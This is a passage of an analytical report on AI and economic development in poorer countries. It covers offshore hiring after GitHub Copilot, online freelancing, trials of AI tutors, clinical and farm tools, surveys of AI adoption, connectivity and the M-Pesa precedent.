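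*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) provides direct evidence on hiring from 5,414 multinationals with 45 million workers. All the companies used GitHub, a platform for storing and reviewing code, and from January 2023 they could add GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. Early adopters were already hiring faster, so a simple comparison of companies with and without Copilot would be misleading. Raymond and Dillon instead used the dates of each company's GitHub contract reviews, which companies had scheduled before Copilot existed. Companies found it easier to buy the tool during a review.

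A year after its review, a company was 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than a company still waiting for its review, and it hired 7.6 percent fewer technical workers a month. Only some companies bought Copilot because of the review, so the effect on those companies must be larger than the average. Raymond and Dillon estimate that technical hiring at those companies fell by 29 percent, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 percent, while hiring of experienced ones did not change. The companies did not dismiss more people.

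India is these companies' main engineering base outside their home countries. If AI made distant engineers easier to work with, for example by explaining an unfamiliar program to a new recruit in Bangalore, companies should have moved some hiring to India. Raymond and Dillon found no sign of this. Their estimates suggest a somewhat steeper slowdown in India than at headquarters, perhaps because companies send well-defined coding tasks abroad and AI does those best.

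The study is the strongest evidence so far that AI in client companies reduces hiring in a poorer country, but it measures only the multinationals' own employees. It would miss a company that hired fewer engineers in its Indian office but paid TCS for more work. Its data also end in June 2025, when Copilot mainly suggested lines of code and answered questions. Newer systems can finish whole software tasks, so the effect may have grown. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, although a finding that Copilot reduces hiring does not obviously serve the company's interests.

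### Freelancers on online platforms

A graduate in Dhaka can sell writing, design or programming directly to foreign clients through websites such as Upwork. UNDP's *Lessons from online gig work in India and Indonesia* (2025) cites the Online Labour Index, which the International Labour Organization runs with Oxford University, as showing that a large share of workers on these platforms are in India, Bangladesh and Pakistan. Most of these workers are not included in Nasscom's industry counts.

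*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) cites a study by Demirci and colleagues, which found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs that AI could easily do fell by 21 percent relative to posts for jobs with more manual work. After image generators appeared, posts for image creation fell by 17 percent. Both falls are relative, like those in the job advertisement studies, and may overstate the loss.

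Xiang Hui and two co-authors tracked individual Upwork freelancers instead of job posts in a study they describe in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer*. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the occupations most exposed to AI got about 2 percent fewer monthly contracts and earned about 5 percent less. Those with the best records did no better than others, and may have done worse. In the American payroll data, by contrast, experience seems to protect workers. A freelancer who has never met the client has less of the knowledge of customers and systems that an experienced employee has.

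Generative AI also helps freelancers who aren't native English speakers, including many in poorer countries, compete with those who are, according to research summarized in *Levelling the playing field* (Wong, 2025). If AI makes everyone's English equally good, clients have more reason to choose by price, and a writer in Dhaka can charge less than one in Denver. AI could then shift freelance work toward poorer countries even as the total amount of work shrinks.

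Much of the benefit might still go to clients. Freelancers in Bangladesh compete for foreign clients in a market with far more workers than jobs. Suppose 100 writers each produce one article a day and sell it for $20. Then suppose AI lets each write three, the price falls to $10, and clients order 200 articles a day. The writers still earn $2,000 in total, but 67 of them can do all the work. Those 67 earn $30 each instead of $20, and the other 33 earn nothing. A writer can't avoid this by refusing to use AI, because she would have to sell her one article for $10. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* calls the position of Bangladeshi freelancers an "adoption bind".

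### Taxes, visas and laws against offshoring

Governments in rich countries have also made offshoring harder since 2025, which could cut the same jobs as AI. US policy matters most because US companies are the largest buyers of Indian and Philippine services.

A tax law passed in July 2025 lets American companies immediately deduct the cost of developing software in the United States, but makes them spread the deduction over 15 years if the work is done abroad. At a tax rate of 21 percent, $100 of programming in Texas saves the company $21 in tax that year. At an interest rate of 8 percent, the delayed deductions for $100 of programming in India are worth only about $12 today. The Indian work costs about $88 after tax instead of $79, an increase of 11 percent. Indian programmers are still far cheaper than American ones, so this change alone is unlikely to reverse much offshoring, but it adds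 to the pressure on suppliers' prices.

In September 2025, the US government imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which Indian companies use to send engineers to work at clients' offices. The fee makes these companies more expensive to use, but it also gives clients a reason to let engineers do the work from India, so it could either reduce or increase jobs there. Business Standard reports that tougher visa policy has led large Indian companies to hire more local contractors in the United States, which raised TCS's costs. Tariffs affect service exports less directly because they apply to goods, but an American retailer that pays more for imported clothes may postpone a software project.

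Proposed US rules threaten call centers more directly. The bipartisan Keep Call Centers in America bill would publicly list companies that move call centers abroad and restrict their access to federal grants and loans. It would also require companies to tell callers where an agent is, or that they are talking to AI, and let callers ask for an agent in the United States. The US Federal Communications Commission has separately proposed measures to bring call-center work back to the United States. Punongbayan writes in The Straits Times that clients who expect new rules may delay expansion in the Philippines before any take effect.

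Morocco had a similar shock in August 2026, when France banned most sales calls to people who had not agreed to receive them. The Moroccan government had warned that the ban could eliminate 40,000 to 50,000 jobs. If Moroccan call centers that sold by phone shrink in 2027, the ban will be a better first explanation than AI.

Hiring in the client's country can help separate the effects of AI from those of American policy. A rule against offshoring should move work back to American employees, while AI should reduce hiring in the same occupations in both countries. Copilot reduced technical hiring at headquarters as well as in India, which is consistent with AI as the cause. Companies with early and late contract reviews faced the same taxes and visa rules, so these can't explain the difference between them. No comparable study exists for call centers, and most of the new American measures came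 after the Copilot data end. Some of the slowdown in Philippine hiring since then may therefore be due to American politics, but the industry's totals aren't enough to tell how much.

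## Trials of AI tools with workers, pupils and patients

A smaller market for offshore office work would do less harm if AI also raised incomes at home. The World Bank makes the fullest case that it can in its World Development Report 2026. It describes a form of leapfrogging in which countries give people expert help without first spending generations training experts. The argument has three steps:

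1. Poor countries have too few teachers, clinicians, farm advisers and managers.
2. AI can supply some of their expertise cheaply.
3. Better services and better-run firms then raise incomes and create jobs.

Farm advisers and doctors are in short supply. The UN's food agency recommends one farm adviser for every 500 to 2,000 rural people, but a public adviser in Nigeria may serve 5,000 to 10,000 farmers. Training a doctor takes almost a decade. The Bank reasons that a technology helps most where what it supplies is scarcest, so AI advice should be worth more in rural Nigeria than in Germany. But that is true only if advice is what people lack, because a farmer who can't afford fertilizer gains nothing from knowing the right dose.

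Researchers have tested AI tools in schools, clinics, farms, small businesses and call centers. Most of their studies test whether AI can supply expertise, and very few test whether doing so raises incomes or creates jobs.

### Maths and English tutors in West Africa

Rori is a maths tutor that pupils use through WhatsApp. It explains a small topic, sets questions, and gives pupils who get stuck a hint and then a worked answer. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in 11 Ghanaian schools belonging to Rising Academies, the network that created Rori. Pupils in five randomly chosen schools used it for two half-hour sessions a week during study periods. Between February and August 2023, they gained 5.1 points on a 35-question test, compared with 2.1 points in the other six schools. The extra cost was about $5 per pupil.

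The difference equals 0.36 standard deviations, the unit researchers use to compare results from different tests. A gain of that size would move an average pupil ahead of about 64 percent of pupils who didn't use the tool.

The result is less certain than it looks. The researchers assigned whole schools to use Rori but tested the difference as if they had assigned each pupil separately. If a tenth of the variation in pupils' progress came from differences between schools, the margin of error would be about 2.3 times as wide, and the result would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. About 30 percent of pupils in the Rori schools missed the final test, compared with 20 percent in the other schools. The Rori pupils also did an extra hour of maths a week, so some of their gain may come from practice that a worksheet could have provided.

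De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) ran a larger trial in Nigeria for the World Bank, described in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*. They invited first-year senior secondary pupils at nine public schools in Benin City to join an after-school English program, and chose participants at random from the 52 percent who were interested. For six weeks in 2024, pairs of pupils shared a computer and worked with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. Teachers supplied the opening prompt for each of the 12 sessions and kept pupils on task.

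Pupils offered a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a final test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. The program had taught them about AI, so the 0.24 gain in English alone is a better guide to its effect. They also scored 0.21 higher on the school English exam, which covered the whole year's syllabus. This is the most convincing result because the schools set the exam independently.

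Dropout was a bigger problem than in Ghana. Only 64 percent of the pupils offered a place and 50 percent of the comparison group took the final test. The gain remained when De Simone and colleagues adjusted for the dropout, but it fell to 0.16 when they left out the largest school. As in Ghana, the comparison group got no extra teaching, so the trial can't separate the effect of AI from that of 18 more hours of supervised English.

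De Simone and colleagues write that the six weeks produced as much learning as 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary school. The comparison depends on how little pupils learn in ordinary classes. The conversion the World Bank uses assumes that pupils in low- and middle-income countries gain only about 0.21 standard deviations a year, so a gain of 0.31 counts as about a year and a half. The researchers also project that a full school year of sessions could add up to 2.2 standard deviations. By the same conversion, that would be more than ten years of schooling, which is not believable, because gains almost certainly shrink as pupils master the easier material.

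The program produced an estimated 3.2 years' worth of learning per $100, which implies a cost of roughly $50 to $60 per pupil. That is cheap compared with most programs, but about ten times the cost of Rori. Pupils from better-off homes and those with higher earlier marks gained more, possibly because some of the poorest had hardly used a computer.

### When AI does the pupils' work

The World Bank pooled 17 estimates from six randomized studies of AI tutoring in China, Ghana, Nigeria, Türkiye and the United States. The average gain was 0.12 standard deviations, equivalent to about half a year of schooling. Three of the four largest estimates come from Ghana and Nigeria. Pupils in weak schools may have more to gain from a tutor, but the African results are probably also inflated because the comparison groups got no extra lessons.

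The lowest estimate comes from Türkiye, where Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave one group of pupils a plain chat program and another a version designed to give hints instead of answers. Both groups did better while practicing. When the researchers took the tools away, pupils who had used the plain version did worse than pupils who had never had AI, probably because they had let it solve the problems. Pupils who had used the hints largely avoided this harm but did no better than pupils without AI.

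Most pupils won't use AI the way the Nigerian pupils did, with a teacher in the room and prompts designed to make them think. A 15-year-old doing homework on a parent's phone is more like the Turkish pupils who used the plain chat program. The trials in Ghana and Nigeria are good evidence for organized tutoring programs but weak evidence that access to a chatbot improves learning.

Two trials in rich countries kept human tutors involved. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, which runs an online maths platform, studied 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Expert tutors checked every message drafted by an AI model and approved 76 percent with almost no changes. Pupils learned at least as much as those who chatted with human tutors directly. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) describes an American trial with 783 tutors. Pupils were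 about 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic if their tutor had AI help. Both methods require a trained tutor, and many African schools don't have one to spare. But if most AI messages need almost no correction, one tutor might supervise many more pupils.

### Fewer mistakes in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of study and a year's internship treat most patients. Its AI Consult tool checks a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. If the signal is red, the clinician must read a warning before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool at 15 clinics. Independent doctors then graded a sample of the records.

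Clinicians with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. The tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in about 35 percent of visits and a treatment error in about 55 percent. Clinicians also seemed to learn from the warnings. The share of visits that would have triggered a red signal at the start of the visit fell from 45 to 35 percent during the study.

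The effect on patients' health is less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Most patients recover from minor illnesses anyway, so about 50,000 would have had to answer the calls for the study to reliably detect such a small difference. The doctors graded written records, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care.

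Penda was unusually well prepared for AI. It had used electronic records since 2017. An earlier system of simple rules and other quality efforts had raised compliance with national treatment guidelines from 40 to over 90 percent without AI. When Penda first offered AI advice, clinicians had to click a button to get it, and they did so in only about 60 percent of visits. The benefits grew after managers started to coach staff. A rural clinic with paper records would probably gain much less at first, and might gain more from simple rules than from AI.

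PROMPTS is a Kenyan service that sends mothers advice and answers their questions by text message. The World Bank reports that in a randomized trial across 40 health facilities, mothers who used it learned more about health and sought care more often for themselves and their babies. These extra visits help only if clinics have staff and medicine available.

AI can also save or waste money depending on what a health system already has. In the Indian state of Maharashtra, software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis was cheaper and more accurate than human readers. In Nigeria, health workers tried similar software with portable X-ray machines in villages they had already screened for symptoms. They found only eight more cases, at a much higher cost. The software can also find people who have tuberculosis but no symptoms, so it may prevent infections that these cost comparisons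 leave out.

In a review for the World Bank, Sautmann and Weinert found nearly 10,000 studies of AI in health care, but only 57 that tested a tool for frontline staff with real patients in a low-resource setting. Of those, 17 measured the tool's effect on health, the quantity or quality of care, or cost.

### Advice for farmers

Farm advice had become much cheaper before generative AI. According to the World Bank, sending advisers to visit farmers costs about $30 to $35 per farmer a year. Showing groups of farmers a video costs about $3.50, and advice by recorded phone call can cost as little as 15 cents. Generative AI can't lower the cost much further, but it could answer a farmer's questions about her own field in her own language.

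The best evidence on phone advice comes from Ama Krushi, a service in the Indian state of Odisha that now reaches more than 7 million farmers. A randomized study in 2025 found that the service raised harvests and reduced severe crop losses, with benefits worth 9 to 15 times the cost. Ama Krushi began in 2018 and added AI features later, so the study is better evidence for cheap phone advice than for generative AI.

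Claims about AI advisers themselves are based on weaker comparisons. Users of Virtual Agronomist, which operates in seven African countries, had yields 1.4 to 1.9 times those of neighbors who didn't use it. The Bank acknowledges that farmers who sign up may already be more skilled or have more money for fertilizer. In Ethiopia, wheat yields rose by 38 percent when a program gave more than 50,000 farmers fertilizer advice for their own plots instead of a standard recommendation. This suggests that plot-specific advice can raise yields substantially, at least where fertilizer is available.

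Better forecasts may be the most useful form of AI for farmers, because everyone in a district can use the same one. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts led some farmers to spend up to a third more on their crops, while others cut back and saved as much as $560.

A wrong answer can do more harm on a farm than in a classroom. A chatbot that recommends too much pesticide can poison a family or destroy a season's food. Advice that works in Kenya's Rift Valley may be wrong for the plains of Bihar in India, so a general model needs local data and someone to check its answers.

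### An AI adviser for small businesses

Some of the missing expertise is in management. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 Kenyan business owners through Facebook advertisements. Their businesses included poultry farms, clothes sellers and fast-food stalls. The researchers gave half of the owners unlimited access to a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp and the other half a standard training guide. They surveyed the owners about revenue and profit four times over about two months.

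On average, the AI adviser made no measurable difference. But owners whose businesses had been doing better than the median did about 15 percent better with it, while the others did about 8 percent worse. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, a 2026 summary for managers by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, puts the weaker group's loss at nearly 10 percent.

The loss among weaker businesses is better established than the gain among stronger ones. In the appendix to the published study, Otis and colleagues report p-values corrected for testing several results at once, which are 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05.

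Owners of weaker and stronger businesses asked similar questions and got similar answers. The average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions, but the two groups differed in which ones they followed. Owners of weaker businesses were more likely to cut prices and buy advertising, which can easily lose money. Owners of stronger ones found changes that suited their business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash.

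Most of these owners were in their twenties, and more than half had finished college. A national program would reach many people with less schooling, who might find the suggestions even harder to judge. Newer models probably give less generic advice than GPT-4 did in 2023, but owners still have to choose among the suggestions.

### Beginners in call centers

In call centers, AI has helped the weakest workers most. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as a software company gradually introduced an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies during text chats, based partly on how the best agents had handled similar problems. Agents with access resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour. Beginners and less skilled agents improved by about 30 percent, while the most experienced hardly got faster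 and gave slightly worse answers. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with six months' experience without it.

The company chose when each team got the assistant, so this was not a randomized trial, but the pattern is strong. Agents who had used the assistant stayed faster when it stopped working, so they had probably learned from it. The opposite happened to the Turkish pupils who used the plain chat program. An agent has to read each suggestion to decide whether to send it to a customer, while a pupil can copy an answer without reading it.

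Otis and colleagues have a good explanation for why AI helped weak customer-support agents but hurt weak business owners. Resetting a customer's account is a well-defined task, and most of the assistant's suggestions were useful, so agents who followed them usually did better. Advice on running a shop varies much more in quality, and an owner who can't tell good suggestions from bad ones may end up worse off than with no advice.

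This weakens the hope that AI will give the most help to people with the least expertise. It seems to do so where the task is narrow and someone has already checked that the answers are good. Choosing standard treatments for common illnesses might meet those conditions, but deciding what a new business should sell probably doesn't.

### More beginners, or fewer jobs

A tool that helps beginners can open an occupation to more people and also reduce the number of workers it needs. Suppose a call center must resolve 240 queries an hour, and newly hired graduates resolve four an hour each. The center employs 60 graduates. School leavers could resolve only 3.2 an hour, too few to satisfy the client, so the center hires none.

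If an AI assistant makes both groups 30 percent faster, graduates resolve 5.2 queries an hour, and the center needs only 46 of them. School leavers now resolve 4.16, which is enough to satisfy the client, and 58 of them could do all the work. If school leavers cost less than $4 an hour, the center saves money by hiring them instead of graduates, and the number of jobs hardly changes. If they cost more, it keeps 46 graduates and cuts 14 jobs.

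In one outcome, people with less schooling get office jobs that used to require a degree, but graduates lose work and pay falls. In the other, graduates keep their pay, but fewer people have jobs. If clients order 30 percent more work because it is now cheaper, the center needs 60 graduates again.

Hiring data suggest that companies have often responded to AI tools by recruiting fewer beginners, as multinationals did with junior engineers after adopting GitHub Copilot. AI systems that can deal with customers directly are worse for beginners, because they can take over the simple queries beginners used to learn from.

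Schools and clinics serve far fewer people than need them. A clinical officer who uses AI to make better decisions can therefore treat patients who would otherwise have seen nobody, without putting a doctor out of work. The World Bank expects AI to move some tasks, such as screening medical images or identifying crop pests, from scarce specialists to people with less training. This could create good jobs for young people who finished secondary school, but governments would have to pay for most of these, and a ministry that can't afford more nurses won't hire them just because AI makes each one more capable.

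### Small trials and national programs

Programs that serve millions of people will probably have smaller effects than these trials found. The makers of several of the tools helped to test them. Rising Academies staff helped to evaluate Rori, OpenAI staff helped to evaluate AI Consult, and Google tested its own tutoring model. These organizations understand their tools best, but they gain from good results. Disappointing pilots are also less likely to be published.

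The World Bank warns that published pilots may overstate the average effect of AI tutoring. It cites work by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos on "nudges", small changes to letters or forms meant to influence choices. Nudges raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals, but by 1.4 points in a much larger set of trials run by American government teams. Studies of AI may not be as selective, but even a much smaller bias would make a tutoring gain of 0.12 standard deviations hard to detect in a national program.

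Novelty could also inflate the early gains. Pupils may work harder while a device is new, and teachers may try harder when researchers are watching. Nigeria offers some evidence against this, since pupils there seemed to learn little in the first few sessions while they got used to Copilot. But the program lasted only six weeks, and nobody knows whether the pupils would still have been attending after a year.

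Better models could offset some of these losses. Most of the tools in these trials ran on GPT-4 or weaker models, and by late 2026 much stronger models cost far less to use. They make fewer mistakes and understand more languages, which should help pupils, farmers and patients. But they are also better at writing essays for pupils, who may learn less as a result.

### Do incomes and jobs follow?

Few researchers measured whether AI tools raised anyone's income. The table shows what they measured instead.

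| Tool | Main outcomes | Evidence on income |
|---|---|---|
| Rori, Ghana | Maths scores | None |
| Copilot tutoring, Nigeria | English, digital skills and AI knowledge | None |
| AI Consult, Kenya | Clinical errors, patients' recovery | None |
| PROMPTS, Kenya | Mothers' knowledge, use of health care | None |
| Ama Krushi, India | Farming practices, harvests, crop losses | Benefits well above costs |
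| AI weather forecasts, India | Farmers' spending | Savings for some farmers |
| Business adviser, Kenya | Revenue and profit | No average change |
| Call-center assistant, mostly Philippines | Problems resolved per hour | None on household income |

None of these studies used the number of jobs as a main outcome, so the effect of AI tools on employment in poor countries has to be inferred.

Workers with an extra year of schooling earn about 9 percent more on average. If the World Bank's average tutoring gain is worth 0.56 years of schooling and lasts into adulthood, it might raise a pupil's later pay by roughly 5 percent. That is worthwhile at $5 a pupil, but it is only a little over a quarter of the 18 percent gain in income per head that a country can get when its working-age share rises from 55 to 65 percent. The gain from tutoring would also come slowly. People who will be 15 to 24 in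 2035 are now about 6 to 15, so good tutoring could still help many of them, but only if schools introduced it soon. The 9 percent estimate is also based mostly on people with paid jobs. If skills improve but good jobs remain scarce, better-taught graduates will mainly compete with each other.

Small businesses are a more direct source of jobs. Before the Kenyan trial, the average owner made a profit of about 19,500 shillings (around $120) a month. A 15 percent gain would add about $18, enough to pay an employee for 15 hours a month at a minimum wage of about $1.20 an hour. Even an owner with a profit of $340, near the top of the group, could pay for only about 42 hours. The gain would therefore help owners' families much more than unemployed people. Some of it may also have come from rival shops, whose sales the researchers didn't track.

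AI could still create many jobs if it helped a few businesses grow very large, but a two-month trial with 640 owners would almost certainly miss that. Evidence on new companies is not encouraging so far. According to *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026), more people launched products on their own after ChatGPT appeared, but many of these ventures were short-lived, and teams still produced the best ones. A woman in Nairobi who can use AI for her accounts, advertising and customer messages may find it easier to start a business, but may also put off hiring her first employee.

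## Surveys of AI use, electricity and connectivity

An AI maths tutor that works in a few Ghanaian schools will do little for a country unless millions of pupils can use it. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 show that AI has spread quickly among registered firms and educated people in poorer countries. But it has hardly reached the poorest countries, and most people in Sub-Saharan Africa are still offline.

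### Firms

The best data on firms come from a World Bank survey of formal manufacturing, construction and services businesses with at least five employees. It covers 3,813 firms in six developing countries (1,355 in India, 777 in Nigeria, 603 in Mexico, 360 each in Kenya and Thailand, and 358 in Jordan) and 392 in the United States. About a fifth of firms with 5 to 19 employees in the six developing countries used an AI chatbot in their work, compared with a quarter in the United States.

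The figures for any kind of AI are higher. Fewer than 5 percent of the Kenyan and Nigerian firms used AI in 2022, but about 40 percent did by 2025, close to the American rate. India is further behind, at 23.4 percent compared with 42.7 percent in the United States, according to the World Bank.

These figures probably overstate AI use in developing countries. The Bank built the trend by asking when each firm first used AI, so a firm that tried a chatbot once and gave up may still count. Only about three in ten workers at the surveyed firms in developing countries use a computer every day, so an employer that has adopted AI may have given it to a few people in the office. The gap between countries widens for more advanced uses. The Kenyan figure comes from only 360 firms and has a margin of error of at least five percentage points. Firms that don't use AI mostly cite a lack of knowledge and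 high costs.

Africa ranks lower in a second survey, by the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private-sector arm. In June 2025 the IFC surveyed more than 2,200 companies in over 85 countries, all backed by the IFC or by funds it invests in. Roughly 40 percent used AI, according to eTrade for all. The World Bank's *How AI travels* reports that use was lowest in Sub-Saharan Africa and the Middle East. Kenya and Nigeria have two of Africa's largest technology industries, so AI use there is a poor guide to use in Chad or Malawi.

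Both surveys leave out informal businesses, and in low-income and lower-middle-income countries nearly 90 percent of workers are in firms with fewer than ten people. More than half work for themselves. If, for example, 12 percent of a country's workers are in formal firms large enough for the World Bank's survey, and 40 percent of those firms use AI, only about 5 percent of workers have an employer that uses it.

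### People

Estimates of personal use matter more in poor countries, because a self-employed tailor can use a chatbot on her own phone. The main estimates measure different things.

| Measure | Richer countries | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Internet users who use ChatGPT, April 2025 | Nearly 25% (high-income) | 5.8% (upper-middle-income), 4.7% (lower-middle-income), 0.7% (low-income) |
| People aged 15 to 64 who use any generative AI, first half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% |
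| The same, second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% |
| Claude use relative to working-age population, November 2025 (1 = in proportion) | 2.0 (high-income) | About 0.5 (middle-income) |

The World Bank's ChatGPT figures are the only ones in this section that cover low-income countries separately. About 27 percent of people in those countries are online, and about one person in 500 used ChatGPT in April 2025.

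The second and third rows come from Microsoft, which divides the world into a Global North and a Global South. The newest figures are in IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's September release. It describes a widening gap, and the gap did grow in about a year from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points. But AI use grew at nearly the same rate in both groups, by 26 percent in the North and 24 percent in the South.

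Microsoft's method is least reliable in young, labor-abundant countries. In *Measuring AI Diffusion*, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from anonymous data on Microsoft's products and adjust them for how many people have computers and how many use phones instead. Most of the data come from Windows computers and products such as Bing, according to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). People who use AI only on Android phones barely appear in these data, so the estimate for a country such as Tanzania depends heavily on the adjustment. National figures also vary widely within Africa. South Africa's was 23.1 percent in early 2026, according to IT-Online, well above the average for the Global South.

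The first two rows are hard to reconcile. Microsoft's 13.1 percent would be about 20 percent of people online in the Global South, around four times the ChatGPT rate in middle-income countries. The gap is partly because ChatGPT isn't officially available in China, where people use Chinese models. That doesn't explain the low rate in lower-middle-income countries, so the level of use there remains uncertain.

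Anthropic divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age people. In September 2025, it reported a ratio of 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria, meaning that Nigerians used Claude a fifth as much as their numbers would predict. Two months later, India had the second-largest share of Claude use in the world, 5.8 percent, but ranked 101st of 116 countries in use per working-age person, according to Anthropic. The World Bank reported that middle-income countries produced half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch, though they have about three-quarters of the world's people.

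The World Bank's *From predictions to practice* matched Claude conversations to occupations. In middle-income countries, 48 percent of use was in computing occupations and 24 percent in teaching. Low-income countries produced too few conversations to analyze. Anthropic (2026) found that coursework's share of use is highest where income per head is lowest. One would expect students and programmers to be the first to use AI.

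These counts miss some of the people AI helps. For example, they leave out a farmer who gets a recorded call from India's Ama Krushi service, even if software chose the message.

### Electricity, phones and data

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives figures that show how much of the gap comes from connections. In the Global North, 90.1 percent of people are online and 27.5 percent of working-age people used AI in early 2026. In the Global South, the figures were 65.7 and 15.4 percent. Dividing one by the other gives a rough rate of use among people online:

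Global North: 27.5 ÷ 90.1 = 31 percent

Global South: 15.4 ÷ 65.7 = 23 percent

If the South had the North's internet access and 23 percent of its internet users still used AI, total use would rise to about 21 percent, closing nearly half of the gap. This estimate is probably too high, because people who are still offline tend to be older, poorer and less able to read than people already online.

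This problem differs greatly between Sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. Some 900 million people in Sub-Saharan Africa, well over half the population, are offline, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*. India alone has roughly 900 million people online. Nearly all Indian households have electricity, and South Asia's power supply is now more reliable than the average for developing economies, although its broadband is slower. Most adults in Sub-Saharan Africa own a mobile phone, but probably only about a third own a smartphone. Smartphones are more common in South Asia, but women there are much less likely than men to have one.

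More than 500 million people in Sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. The World Bank and its partners aim to connect 300 million of them by 2030 through a program called Mission 300, according to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026). The region's population will grow by around 150 million over the same five years, so several hundred million people would still lack power even if the program met its target.

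In 2024, 32 percent of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity and 68 percent had no consistent internet access. The tutoring program in the Nigerian trial needed both, so at most about a third of these schools could run it. Also, 89 percent of the region's 10-year-olds couldn't read and understand a simple text, so a tutor that communicates in writing would not help most of them.

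Many offline Africans live within range of a mobile internet signal but may not have a suitable phone, know how to use one, or be able to afford data. In poorer countries, a 5-gigabyte mobile package costs more than 15 percent of an average person's budget, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

### What small models change

In October 2026 the World Bank advised African governments to respond to weak connections with "small AI", meaning cheap, locally adapted tools that work on slow networks, according to Whitehead (2026) in *World Bank Tells Sub-Saharan Africa to Build Small AI, Not Frontier Systems*. The term covers models small enough to run on a phone or laptop without a connection. It also covers narrow services that people reach by text or voice call, while a large model runs in a distant data center.

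Whether a model fits on a phone depends mainly on its parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned:

memory in gigabytes ≈ billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 1 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, needs half a gigabyte of memory and fits on a cheap phone. One with 8 billion needs 4 gigabytes, which is all the memory many low-cost phones have. The largest models need hundreds of gigabytes. A model that fits on a phone therefore contains much less knowledge than ChatGPT, and the gap is likely to be wider in languages such as Hausa, which have little written text online.

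Running a model on the phone saves little money on data when questions and answers are written. If each exchange uses 50 kilobytes, a farmer who asks ten questions a day needs 15 megabytes a month, or 0.3 percent of a 5-gigabyte package. Photos and speech use far more. The main benefit is that the tool works without a signal, and the main drawback is that the farmer needs a smartphone.

Narrow tasks suit these models best. Nuru, an app that runs offline, diagnosed diseased cassava leaves more accurately than government farm advisers did.

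A voice call reaches anyone with a basic phone, including people who can't read, but somebody has to pay for the airtime. At 2 cents a minute, a three-minute call each week costs about $3 a year, twenty times as much as the cheapest services that send farmers recorded messages.

Medical tools, like farm advice, need to suit local conditions. In a Nigerian clinic, an AI system trained on data from high-income countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. The local records and skilled staff needed to fix such problems are scarcest in the poorest countries.

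### Mobile money in Kenya

People who expect AI to let poor countries skip stages of development often point to M-Pesa, a mobile money service that the Kenyan phone company Safaricom launched in 2007. A customer gives cash to an agent, usually a small shopkeeper, who credits her phone account. She sends the money by text message, and the recipient collects cash from an agent nearby. Before M-Pesa, a man working in Nairobi might have sent money to his parents with a bus driver. Few Kenyans had bank accounts, and M-Pesa let millions of them send money without waiting for banks to build branches everywhere.

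The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack surveyed Kenyan households several times between 2008 and 2014, comparing places where the number of nearby M-Pesa agents grew quickly in the early years with places where it grew slowly. In *Science* in 2016, they estimated that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, about 2 percent of Kenya's total, out of extreme poverty. An earlier paper of theirs suggests one reason. When illness or a failed harvest lowered a family's income, families without M-Pesa cut their spending by about 7 percent, while families with it barely cut theirs because relatives could send help.

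Safaricom and its agents chose where to open, so agents may have multiplied in places that were about to do well anyway. Milford Bateman and two co-authors disputed the result in 2019, arguing that it ignored failed businesses and growing debt. The finding that transfers protect families in bad times seems more secure than the estimate of how many people escaped poverty.

M-Pesa did much less for jobs. Suri and Jack estimated that 185,000 women moved from farming into small businesses or trade, which mostly means self-employment. Kenya had roughly 110,000 agents by 2014, about the number of people who reach working age there every five weeks, and most agents already had a shop. More than 80 percent of Kenyan workers outside small-scale farming still have informal jobs. A service can reach nearly every household and reduce poverty without adding many employers.

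M-Pesa also had advantages that AI tools may lack. Kenyans already paid to send money home, the service worked on the simplest phones, and most phone users were Safaricom customers. The central bank let it start without a banking license. M-Pesa didn't succeed everywhere, and it closed in South Africa in 2016 and in India in 2019.

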